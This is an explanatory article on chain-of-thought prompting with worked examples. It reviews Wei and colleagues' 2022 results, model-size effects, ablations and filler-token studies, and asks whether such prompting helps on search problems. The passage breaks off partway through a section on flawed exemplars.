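# Chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples: what it does for language models, and how far it helps on problems that need search

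## What is chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples?

Chain-of-thought prompting is a way to get a large language model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The user puts a few solved problems, with their working written out, before the real question, and the model continues the pattern by writing out its own working. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) and found large gains on arithmetic word problems and other multi-step tasks.

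### Tokens, prompts and exemplars

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the opening "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44 and "the" with 0.33. To produce text, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. The model therefore writes strictly from left to right, and what it has already written is part of the input for what it writes next.

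A prompt is the text a user gives a language model to continue. It can hold a question, an instruction, or several solved examples of a task followed by a new case for the model to finish. Prompts with solved examples became prominent in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Until then, the usual way to make a language model good at a particular task was fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left GPT-3's weights unchanged and put the examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3 percent right with only an instruction, 68.0 percent with one example and 71.2 percent with many.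 The last figure beat the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up.

Researchers call this in-context learning, though no change to the model lasts beyond the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin explain that only the context and the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) change. It is still unclear why the examples help. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from them or recognises one from its training data. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) call the mechanism largely unknown and offer a partial account, in which running a transformer (the usual design of such networks) with the examples in the prompt is mathematically equivalent to running it without them on slightly altered weights. On this account, the examples work like a small, temporary round of training.

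Wei and colleagues call the solved problems in a prompt exemplars. In standard prompting, which GPT-3 popularised, an exemplar consists of a question and its final answer. Chain-of-thought prompting adds the reasoning steps between the two.

### The same question with and without steps

The opening example in their paper uses one exemplar, about tennis balls, and one new question, about apples in a cafeteria. The table gives both prompts, slightly shortened, and the model's replies.

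| | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar: question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same |
| Exemplar: answer | The answer is 11. | Roger starts with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. How many are there? | The same |
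| Model's reply | The answer is 27. (wrong) | 23 − 20 = 3. They bought 6 more, so 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. (right) |

The two prompts differ only in the steps added to the exemplar's answer. Neither contains an instruction to reason or any hint about cafeterias. After the short exemplar, a model following the pattern gives a number straight away, so it has to get from the question to the total without writing any intermediate steps. After the long one, it writes a small sum, then another, and has already written the 9 by the time it reaches "The answer is".

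The steps between the question and the answer are the chain of thought, or trace. The trace comes before the answer, so it can affect what the model answers. Explanations usually come after the answer, where they can't affect it because the model writes from left to right. The steps don't have to be arithmetic. Another exemplar in the same paper asks whether a pear would sink in water, and its trace gives the density of a pear, compares it with that of water and concludes that the pear would float.

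### Where the idea came from

Researchers had tried written steps for some years before 2022, mostly by training models on them. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, 2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written rationale that works through the steps. Paid crowdworkers wrote some 70,000 of these. The researchers then trained a model from scratch to produce the rationale first and the letter of the correct option last. Standard models of the time did no better than chance, while the new model doubled the baseline's accuracy. Without the rationales, the model failed because it had too many possible calculations to consider.

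In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned pretrained GPT-3 models on worked solutions. For this they commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps, with solutions in ordinary prose. One of their side experiments tested whether writing out the steps helped. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of the test problems when fine-tuned to write the full solution, and 5.2 percent when fine-tuned to give only the final answer.

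In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) explained why writing out intermediate steps helps a language model, and later work often repeats their explanation. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation before it produces each token, so if it has to answer at once, a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one. Intermediate tokens remove that limit and give the model somewhere to store partial results, which the group called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad first adds 9 and 7 and records the digit 6 and the carry 1, then moves to the next column. After fine-tuning on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits, sufficiently large models could add with a scratchpad, while models trained without one failed at every size the group tried.

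The method introduced in 2022 obtained reasoning traces by prompting alone, with no large training set and no change to the weights, whereas earlier work had relied mainly on fine-tuning. Wei and Zhou (2022), in their blog post *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, and most accounts since attribute the earlier traces entirely to fine-tuning. This is slightly too strong, because Nye and colleagues had also tried scratchpads with only examples in the prompt. Their model of 137 billion parameters went from 8.8 to 20.1 percent correct at evaluating polynomials when its four examples showed each term worked out separately. But that was a side result in a paper mainly about training, and the steps followed a fixed notation designed for one task.

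Wei and colleagues used prompting alone, with the steps written in everyday language. They wrote eight exemplars by hand, did not tune them, and used the same eight for four of their five collections of word problems. The exemplars raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, from 18 to 57 percent, slightly above the best earlier system, which Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned on thousands of solutions.

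Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) later proposed zero-shot chain of thought in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. The prompt contains no exemplars, only the question and a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Once the model has written its reasoning trace, a second prompt elicits the final answer.

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), to write long reasoning traces without needing examples of them in the prompt. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

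### Problems that need search

In the cafeteria question, each step follows from the last. Once a model understands the story, the only sensible steps are to subtract 20 from 23 and then add 6 to the result. It can misread the story or make an arithmetic mistake, but it never has to choose between two steps that both look right.

Suppose instead that a host must seat eight guests at two tables of four. The guests are a family of three, two couples, and a friend who came alone. The only rule is that people who came together must sit at the same table.

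The host seats the first couple at table one. The friend goes there too, since there is room and no rule forbids it. The family of three takes table two. Each table now has one free seat, but the second couple needs two together. The host has reached a dead end, a position that breaks no rule but cannot lead to a solution. The host then returns to an earlier choice and changes it, which is called backtracking. The friend moves to table two, and the second couple takes the free seats at table one.

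A search problem is a problem of this kind. Several next steps look possible, some of them lead to dead ends, and one usually cannot tell which without trying. With eight guests a careful host would see the trouble coming, but that foresight runs out quickly. Lewis and Carroll (2016), in *Creating Seating Plans*, count the ways of placing 48 guests at six tables of eight:

$$\frac{48!}{(8!)^6} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{33}$$

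A computer that checked a billion seating plans a second would need about 90 million billion years to check them all. Backtracking is faster than checking every plan, because a broken rule near the start rules out every plan that begins the same way. Even so, Lewis and Carroll point out that deciding whether guests who dislike each other can all be kept apart, for a given number of tables, is NP-complete. This means that a finished plan is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient method that finds one in every case. They cite two researchers who used commercial optimisation software to plan the seating for their own wedding, with 107 guests and 11 tables. After 36 hours, the software had found an acceptable plan but had not proved that it was the best.

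The tennis-ball exemplar has no wrong turn in it, and a model that copies its form will write one line of steps towards one answer. Cobbe and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that a model writing a solution token by token had no mechanism for correcting its own errors, so a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable. A recent survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), attributes the problem to the format itself, because neither a chain of thought nor a scratchpad keeps a set of alternative positions to return to. Traces usually take this form, but although a model cannot erase a token, it can write that a choice has failed and return to an earlier one, as reasoning models do. It is less clear whether a few exemplars will lead an ordinary model to do the same, and puzzles such as the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24,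 have become a common test of this.

### Three separate questions

Claims that "chain of thought works", or that it fails, often run together three questions that need different experiments.

Does the written trace help? To find out, one compares a model that writes steps with the same model answering directly.

To measure how much worked examples help, compare prompts with and without them when the model writes a trace in both cases. Kojima and colleagues tested this on MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems, with OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The model got 17.7 percent right with neither examples nor the step-by-step phrase, and 33.8 percent with eight examples that didn't show steps. It got 78.7 percent with the phrase alone, and 93.0 percent with eight examples that showed steps. So on this task and this model, most of the gain came with the trace, and the worked examples added a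 further 14 points.

Changing the prompt cannot show whether a model was trained to search, because that training changes the weights. If a reasoning model solves a seating plan with no worked examples in its prompt, the result is evidence about its training. It does not show whether worked examples would have led an ordinary model to the same plan.

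## What did Wei and colleagues test, and what did they find?

Wei and colleagues ran the comparison from the cafeteria example on twelve sets of questions. Five were arithmetic word problems, five required everyday knowledge, and two were small puzzles with letters and coins.

### Models, questions and prompts

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models. Three were from Google. LaMDA came in five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters, PaLM in three, of 8, 62 and 540 billion, and UL2 in one, of 20 billion. The other two families were from OpenAI. The group tested four versions of GPT-3, which they presumed to range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and Codex, a model for writing code, whose size they don't give.

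The word problems range widely in difficulty. In an easy one, from the SingleOp part of the MAWPS collection, a box holds 7 bottle caps, Linda adds 7 more, and the solver must find the total. A GSM8K problem takes several steps. In one, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150 percent, and the solver must find his profit. The other collections are SVAMP, ASDiv and AQuA, a set of algebra problems that Ling and colleagues gathered.

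In one of the eight hand-written exemplars, Olivia has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each. The trace calculates that the bagels cost 15 dollars, then subtracts 15 from 23. None of the eight exemplars needs more than two steps, but GSM8K problems take up to eight, so many of the test questions require more steps than any exemplar shows. For AQuA, Wei and colleagues used four problems with solutions from its training set. Each of the other tasks had its own small set of exemplars, with traces in the same everyday style.

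Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding for every model, always taking the most probable next token, so each question got one trace and one answer. They mention that later work got better scores by sampling many answers and taking the most common one.

The baseline was standard prompting. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that 16 of 20 published comparisons, including this one, did not prevent the model from writing out its reasoning in the baseline too. If it does, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting looks smaller than it is. This probably matters little for the 2022 result, because exemplars without steps seem to keep most models to short answers. When Ariel and colleagues showed 29 newer models five solved questions with bare answers, the share of replies longer than 16 tokens on GSM8K fell from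 43.7 to 4.0 percent.

### Scores on word problems and everyday knowledge

The largest PaLM model improved on all ten sets of word problems and everyday questions, but by very different amounts. The table gives the percentage it got right.

| Questions | What they ask | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Word problems of two to eight steps | 17.9 | 56.9 |
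| SVAMP | Short word problems with varied structure | 69.4 | 79.0 |
| ASDiv | Word problems of many kinds | 72.1 | 73.9 |
| AQuA | Algebra, multiple choice | 25.2 | 35.8 |
| MAWPS | Word problems, mostly of one or two steps | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, multiple choice | 78.1 | 79.9 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that combine several facts | 68.6 | 77.8 |
| Date Understanding | A date to infer from a short description | 49.0 | 65.3 |
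| Sports Understanding | Whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 80.5 | 95.4 |
| SayCan | A request to turn into a list of robot actions | 80.8 | 91.7 |

On GSM8K, PaLM narrowly beat an earlier system that had scored 55 percent. That system combined a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier, a second model trained to score candidate solutions. Fine-tuned GPT-3 without the verifier scored 33 percent. Codex did better than PaLM, improving from 19.7 to 63.1 percent with chain-of-thought prompting.

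The gain was largest where problems took several steps and standard prompting did badly. This is clearest in MAWPS, which has four parts. On SingleOp, an easy part, PaLM scored 94.1 percent with either prompt, while GPT-3 fell from 90.9 to 88.8 with chain-of-thought prompting. On AddSub, also easy, PaLM lost two points. On MultiArith, the only part made up of multi-step problems, PaLM rose from 42.2 to 94.7 percent. The MAWPS score is the average of the four parts, so MultiArith accounts for more than nine-tenths of PaLM's 14-point gain in the table.

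Results on questions about everyday knowledge were more mixed. On Sports Understanding, PaLM scored 95.4 percent, compared with 84 percent for an unaided sports enthusiast. On StrategyQA, it beat the previous best score of 69.4 percent, though Wei and colleagues give PaLM's score as 75.6 percent in the main text and 77.8 in their full results. On CommonsenseQA, chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score by less than two points, while GPT-3 fell from 79.5 to 73.5 percent and Codex from 82.3 to 77.9. One likely reason is that these questions require little reasoning. One worked example asks what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen, and its reasoning only restates the requirement and names the option that meets it, a blotter.

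### How large a model has to be

Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only in models with about 100 billion parameters, and that it lowers the performance of most models below 10 billion. They called it an emergent ability, meaning one that could not be predicted by extrapolating from small models. These are their GSM8K scores, in percent.

| Model | Parameters | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
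|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The figure of 100 billion parameters doesn't fit these numbers well. Chain-of-thought prompting tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, and raised it from 7.3 to 73.7 percent on MultiArith. Size doesn't explain the differences between model families either. The 62-billion PaLM scored twice as high as the largest LaMDA with fewer than half the parameters. GPT-3 gained 31 points at 175 billion parameters, while LaMDA gained 8 at 137 billion. Wei and colleagues cautioned that size tends to go together with other factors, such as the amount of computation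 used in training.

Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model. In 20 the model had misunderstood the question, in 18 it had left out one step, and 7 had other errors. One problem has Tracy cut a wire 4 feet long into pieces of 6 inches. The 62-billion model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540-billion model first converted 4 feet to 48 inches and got 8. The larger model fixed 12 of the 18 missing steps but only 6 of the 20 misunderstandings. Weak arithmetic also lowered smaller models' scores. When a program redid the arithmetic in UL2's chains of thought, the model's score on MAWPS rose from 19.1 to 42.7 percent.

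Later work found a much lower threshold. Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, tested 23 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, using the 2022 exemplars. Outside one family of models, success rates were markedly higher above 1.6 billion parameters than below 1.5 billion. This threshold is for answering well with the exemplars in the prompt, which isn't quite the same as gaining from them. CommonsenseQA is also the task on which PaLM gained least.

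GSM8K allows a more direct comparison. In *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved about 64 and 83 percent of 500 test problems with no exemplars in the prompt. These scores were measured before the study's own training. PaLM reached 57 percent with eight exemplars and about 350 times as many parameters as the smaller Qwen2.5 model.

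Models well under 100 billion parameters can also gain a great deal from writing out a trace. Ariel and colleagues tested 29 models, none with more than 35 billion parameters. The one-third of models that gained the most scored an average of 69 points higher on GSM8K when the prompt told them to think step by step than when it asked for only the answer. The prompts contained no exemplars, so this is evidence only about the trace.

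*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the falling threshold to better methods and to fine-tuning for chain of thought. It adds that a far smaller model can learn a large model's way of reasoning through distillation, which means training on the large model's outputs. Developers now also build small models to reason from the start. *Exstill* (2026) lists several that write out their reasoning unless told not to, the smallest with 1.7 billion parameters. The figure of 100 billion parameters describes models trained by the usual methods of 2022, and it was too high even for those.

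Whether larger models still gain more from chain of thought than smaller ones depends partly on how researchers get the direct answers used for comparison. Ariel and colleagues tested eight series of models on competition mathematics, each series released by one developer in several sizes. When the prompt simply asked for an answer without reasoning, the larger models gained more in seven of the series. When the researchers instead wrote the start of the answer for the model and cut off its output after a few words, the larger models gained more in only four.

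### Reading the traces by hand

A model can reach a correct answer through unsound steps, so Wei and colleagues read the reasoning that the largest LaMDA model wrote for 50 GSM8K problems it answered correctly and 50 it answered wrongly.

Almost all the traces behind correct answers were sound. Wei and colleagues report in their main text that two reached the right number by coincidence, but their appendix lists only one, which it reproduces. In that problem, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third jump into the sea, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many remain. The trace works out that 12 jumped in and 12 went into the cave, then gives 12 as the answer without subtracting. The answer is right because the third that remains is also 12.

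The group sorted the wrong traces by how much editing would make them correct:

| What was wrong | Share of the 50 wrong traces |
|---|---|
| Only the arithmetic, as in 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 | 8 percent |
| Only a number in the wrong place | 16 percent |
| One missing step | 22 percent |
| Misunderstood question or incoherent reasoning | 54 percent |

Nearly half of the wrong traces were almost correct. In a typical case with a missing step, Kelian has one recipe with 20 instructions and another with twice as many. The model calculates that the second has 40 but doesn't add the two numbers.

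The sample comes from a model that solved only 14.3 percent of GSM8K, so the sound traces come only from the small share of problems it could solve. GSM8K questions also have open numerical answers, which are hard to get right by luck. The group thought a model was much more likely to reach the right answer through wrong steps on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which include all the sets on everyday knowledge. They did not check those traces in the same way, so the high scores on StrategyQA and Sports Understanding are weaker evidence of sound reasoning than the GSM8K scores are.

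### Other writers and other exemplars

Wei and colleagues cite a study in which reordering the same exemplars changed GPT-3's accuracy on a text classification test from 54.3 to 93.4 percent. Because small changes to a prompt can matter this much, they repeated their experiments with different exemplars, mostly on the largest LaMDA model.

Two more members of the group wrote their own traces for the same eight questions, without instructions on style. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 15.5 and 17.6 percent with these traces, compared with 14.3 percent with the original traces and 6.5 percent with standard prompting. A deliberately terse version gave 11.1 percent. Three sets of eight problems drawn at random from the GSM8K training data, with solutions written by crowdworkers, gave between 12.6 and 12.7 percent. The order of the exemplars had little effect on arithmetic accuracy, and chain-of-thought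 prompting generally kept its advantage when their number changed. Standard prompting did not catch up when given 16 exemplars instead of 8.

For word problems, which examples are used and who writes them matter much less than whether the examples show steps. Wei and colleagues also altered the steps in three ways to find out which part of them produces the gain.

Outside arithmetic, accuracy could depend heavily on who wrote the worked examples. On the coin puzzle, LaMDA got 99.6 percent with one group member's reasoning steps and 71.4 percent with another's, where guessing would give 50. When the group tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two members tried hard but could not write examples that worked, while a third wrote some that let the model solve the task perfectly. The same examples also did not work equally well for every model, as GPT-3's drop in accuracy on CommonsenseQA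 shows.

### Letters, coins and longer problems

The two puzzles test whether a model can apply a procedure to cases longer than those in the exemplars. In the letter task, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The exemplars state the last letter of each word and then join the letters. In the coin task, a coin starts heads up, each of several people either flips it or doesn't, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. The trace counts the flips and checks whether the number is odd or even.

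All the exemplars had two words or two people. The group then tested names of three and four words and coins that passed through three or four people. This tested length generalization, which is solving problems with more steps than the exemplars show. These are the scores of the largest PaLM model, in percent.

| Task and prompt | Two, as in the exemplars | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, standard | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
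| Letters, chain of thought | 99.4 | 94.8 | 63.0 |
| Coins, standard | 98.1 | 49.3 | 54.8 |
| Coins, chain of thought | 100.0 | 98.6 | 90.2 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps sufficiently large models generalize to longer problems. With standard prompting, PaLM could do the coin task for two people but could only guess when there were three. With chain-of-thought prompting, it still got nine in ten right when there were four.

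But the tests behind this claim added only one or two steps, and scores on the letter task already fall steeply within that range. If PaLM had learned to treat each word separately, with the same small risk of error each time, its score should have dropped from 99.4 percent at two words to about 98.8 percent at four. It fell to 63.0. The largest LaMDA model dropped from 77.5 percent at two words to 34.4 at three and 13.5 at four. Later researchers have tested longer versions of such tasks.

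Wei and colleagues called both puzzles toy tasks because the worked examples already show the full structure of the solution, so the model only has to repeat the steps with new names.

### The limits they state

Wei and colleagues leave open whether a network that writes such traces is "actually reasoning". They say a trace suggests how a model may have reached its answer, but that the computation behind the answer is not yet fully understood. They also warn that the steps are not guaranteed to be correct.

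Wei and colleagues also raised two practical concerns. Eight worked examples take little effort to write, but writing enough of them to fine-tune a model could be prohibitively expensive. The method also seemed to need very large models, which are costly to run. The group suggested looking for ways to get the same reasoning from smaller ones, and the need for large models has since eased more than the other limits.

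None of the limits they list concerns problems in which a reasonable step can turn out to be wrong.

### Did any of the tasks need search?

Most of the word problems are like the cafeteria question, where the story largely determines the calculation. AQuA comes closest to requiring search, because algebra problems can sometimes be started in several ways. But its four worked examples all start with an approach that works. For example, the one that counts the keystrokes needed to type the numbers from 1 to 500 immediately groups the numbers by how many digits they have.

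Questions about everyday knowledge involve a different kind of choice. On StrategyQA, a model has to work out which facts are relevant. One worked example asks whether a llama could give birth twice during the war in Vietnam of 1945–46, and its answer immediately states the length of the war and of a llama's pregnancy, then compares them. CommonsenseQA is multiple choice, which resembles search more closely, but a model can judge each option separately, and no later step depends on the one it picks.

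SayCan, the only planning task in the collection, doesn't need search, though planning often does. The robot can find an object, pick it up and put it down, and a typical plan is to find the chips, pick them up, find the user and put them down. In the exemplars, no action gets in the way of a later one. When there is a choice, such as which of several kinds of chips to bring a hungry user, any option will do.

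The letter and coin puzzles offer no choices at all.

So none of the twelve sets requires search, and neither do the exemplars, which Wei and colleagues published in full. Like the tennis-ball trace, each exemplar goes from question to answer without reaching a dead end.

However, Wei and colleagues also suggested that the method might in principle apply to "any task that humans can solve via language". That would include making a seating plan, which people can do by talking through who might sit where. The group expected the largest gains when a large model is given a hard problem with many steps, on which larger models do barely better under standard prompting. Many search problems seem to fit this description. But the group based this expectation on intuition from their experiments, and left tests on more diverse tasks to later work.

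The results may not carry over to problems that need search. In the letter puzzle, a model can repeat the exemplar's steps with new words. In a seating problem, the steps that work for one set of guests may lead to a dead end with another. The model would then have to backtrack within its single trace, which none of the 2022 exemplars demonstrates.

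## Which part of a worked example does the work?

A worked example differs from a bare question and answer in several ways. It leads the model to write more text before it answers, it shows the equation, and it may help the model recall relevant knowledge. Its steps are also logically sound, relevant to the question and in order. Any of these features could produce the gain that Wei and colleagues measured. To tell them apart, researchers run ablations, in which they spoil one feature at a time and measure the change in score.

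Wei and colleagues ran three ablations. The first kept only the equation from each worked example, and they tested it only on word problems. The second replaced the trace with a row of dots, one for each character of the equation. The third kept the full trace but put it after the answer. These are the scores of the largest LaMDA model, in percent.

| Questions | Standard prompting | Full trace | Equation only | Dots | Trace after answer |
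|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 14.3 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| SVAMP | 29.5 | 36.7 | 35.1 | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| ASDiv | 40.1 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 39.4 | 38.6 |
| MAWPS | 43.2 | 57.9 | 50.1 | 41.3 | 43.6 |
| Date Understanding | 21.5 | 26.8 | – | 21.3 | 20.9 |
| Sports Understanding | 59.5 | 85.8 | – | 61.6 | 63.0 |
| Letters (two words) | 5.8 | 77.5 | – | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| Coins (two people) | 49.0 | 99.6 | – | 50.7 | 50.2 |

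### More computation before the answer

Nye and colleagues had argued that a transformer gets more computation with every token it writes before the answer, but this doesn't fully explain why worked examples help. If it did, dots would work as well as words. With dots, LaMDA stayed within about two points of standard prompting on every set. On SayCan's robot plans, PaLM fell from 80.8 percent with standard prompting to 74.2 percent with dots.

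This was a fairly weak test because it used so few dots. The sum 5 + 6 = 11 gives about ten, while the original tennis-ball trace has sixteen words and the sum. But longer filler did no better at the time. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 produce unrelated text such as "a b c d e" before answering, and they did not benefit.

Transformers can learn to compute over dots if trained to. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small model of 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. On lists of twelve strings, the model was 66 percent accurate when it had to answer at once, which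 is close to guessing on this puzzle, and 100 percent accurate when a row of dots came before the answer.

The puzzle suits dots because the work splits into independent pieces. The model can add one pair of strings at each dot, then use its next layer to check for a third string that completes the pair. It learned to do this only when half of its training examples spelled out those pairwise sums. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without them. Dots also didn't help in eight of nine runs after training on traces in which later steps depended on earlier ones, which is how people usually write out their reasoning.

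The theoretical reason is that when a model writes a 6, the 6 becomes input to the next pass, which can build on it. A dot is the same whatever the network has just computed, so it feeds no result back, and the number of dependent steps is limited by the network's layers. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with dots, however many, can still solve only highly parallel problems, whereas with enough written steps it can solve others too. On this account, dots are poorly suited to seating guests, because the host's next move depends on where the last attempt failed.

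Recent models gain from filler without special training for it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems without writing any reasoning first. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 percent right. It got 51 percent when the prompt either added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem or repeated the problem five times, and 300 words of mock Latin worked as well as the numbers. The gain remained when the prompt called the numbers distractors, so it doesn't seem to come from a hint that the model should try harder.

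The effect of filler varies by model. On generated arithmetic expressions, filler that counted to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8 to 58.7 percent but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2 to 31.8 percent with filler, though it gained 15 points when the problem was repeated ten times. Greenblatt acknowledges that filler may help only with arithmetic. A follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), found that accuracy on questions that chain two facts also rises smoothly as filler is added.

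Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, also found gains on DeepSeek V3, with different tasks. Filler dots raised its score on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 percent, but only from 21 to 24 percent on questions that add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. They then translated the network's internal state at each dot into the number it most resembled. Typically the first fact appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were usually there but the sum was missing.

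To test whether the answer depends on these values, Brauer and colleagues copied the internal states at the dots from one system of equations into another. This changed the answer in 35 percent of cases, but the model gave the other problem's answer in only 6 percent. So the internal states at the dots hold part of the calculation, at least on tasks the group chose because they break down cleanly.

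The 2022 result therefore held for the models of its time but no longer holds in general. Extra computation alone still helps much less than written reasoning. On the competition problems where filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45 to 51 percent, the model solved 90.6 percent when it could write out its reasoning first.

### The equation

On easy problems, the trace seems to help almost entirely because it gets the model to write down the right equation. With exemplars that gave only the equation, LaMDA scored 45.9 percent on ASDiv, against 46.6 percent with the full trace, and on SVAMP it kept most of the full trace's gain over standard prompting. On GSM8K, where the problems are harder, it scored slightly below standard prompting.

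Wei and colleagues thought GSM8K word problems were too hard to translate directly into an equation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in 20 minutes of ping pong and 25 percent more in the next 20, and the task is to find his total. With equation-only exemplars, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which takes 25 percent of the minutes instead of the points. The left side happens to equal 9, the correct total, but the model also got the arithmetic wrong. With full traces, it first worked out that 25 percent more than 4 is 5, then added the two scores.

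In a more detailed study, *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) split exemplars into symbols, patterns and text. In word problems the symbols are the numbers, the patterns are the equations and the text is everything else. They altered each separately and tested mainly the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The table shows their changes to one GSM8K exemplar, in which Shawn has five toys and gets two each from his mom and dad, with the traces slightly shortened. Standard prompting scored 10.1 percent.

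| Version | Trace in the exemplar | GSM8K score, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Shawn started with 5 toys. 2 each from mom and dad is 4 more. 5 + 4 = 9. | 27.4 |
| Greek letters for numbers | Shawn started with α toys. β each from mom and dad is λ more. α + λ = π. | 25.7 |
| Wrong sums | As the original, but with mistakes such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4 |
| Unusual word order | With 5 toys, Shawn started. 2 each from mom and dad, if he got, is 4 more. 5 + 4 = 9. | 23.2 |
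| No equation | Shawn started with 5 toys. 2 each from mom and dad is 4 more. | 21.5 |
| Other people and objects | Teddy started with 5 cookies. 2 each from Jenna and Rehan is 4 more. 5 + 4 = 9. | 16.6 |
| Equation only | 5 + (2 × 2) = 9. | 10.0 |

The most surprising result is that an exemplar with Greek letters in place of numbers worked almost as well as the original, even though nobody could check its arithmetic. However, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also put the letters into the exemplar's question, so the trace still fitted the question. The unusual word order, which they modelled on the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, also did limited damage here.

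In the last line, bare equations added nothing, which agrees with the LaMDA result. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh concluded that text and patterns work only together. Their GSM8K figures don't quite support this, because prose without equations kept about two-thirds of the gain. That prose still includes the 4 extra toys, so it contains a good part of the calculation in words.

### Recalled knowledge

Worked examples might help by reminding the model of what it knows about similar problems. If so, it shouldn't matter whether the reasoning comes before or after the answer in each example, because the model reads it either way. Researchers can test this with examples that put the answer first. These contain the same words as ordinary chain-of-thought examples, but a model that follows them commits to an answer before it writes any reasoning.

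LaMDA lost nearly all of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. It scored 6.1 percent on GSM8K, just under standard prompting, and solved none of the letter puzzles. So even if the exemplars help the model recall relevant knowledge, they are of little use unless it also writes its steps before the answer.

The trace can still help with recall, but the recall happens as the model writes. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh give the example of a problem about the total number of legs in a pet shop with 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds. The problem doesn't state how many legs each animal has. After exemplars with full traces, the model wrote that dogs and cats have 4 legs each and birds 2, and reached 48. After equation-only exemplars, it wrote 5 + 2 + 10 = 17. The prose let the model write down the leg counts before it had to calculate.

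### Correct logic

Exemplars might also teach the model how to reason, in which case badly reasoned ones should hurt performance. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the reasoning in each of the eight 2022 exemplars by hand so that it no longer led to the answer, but kept the opening facts and the correct final answer. They also made versions whose steps were sound but out of order, or about something else.

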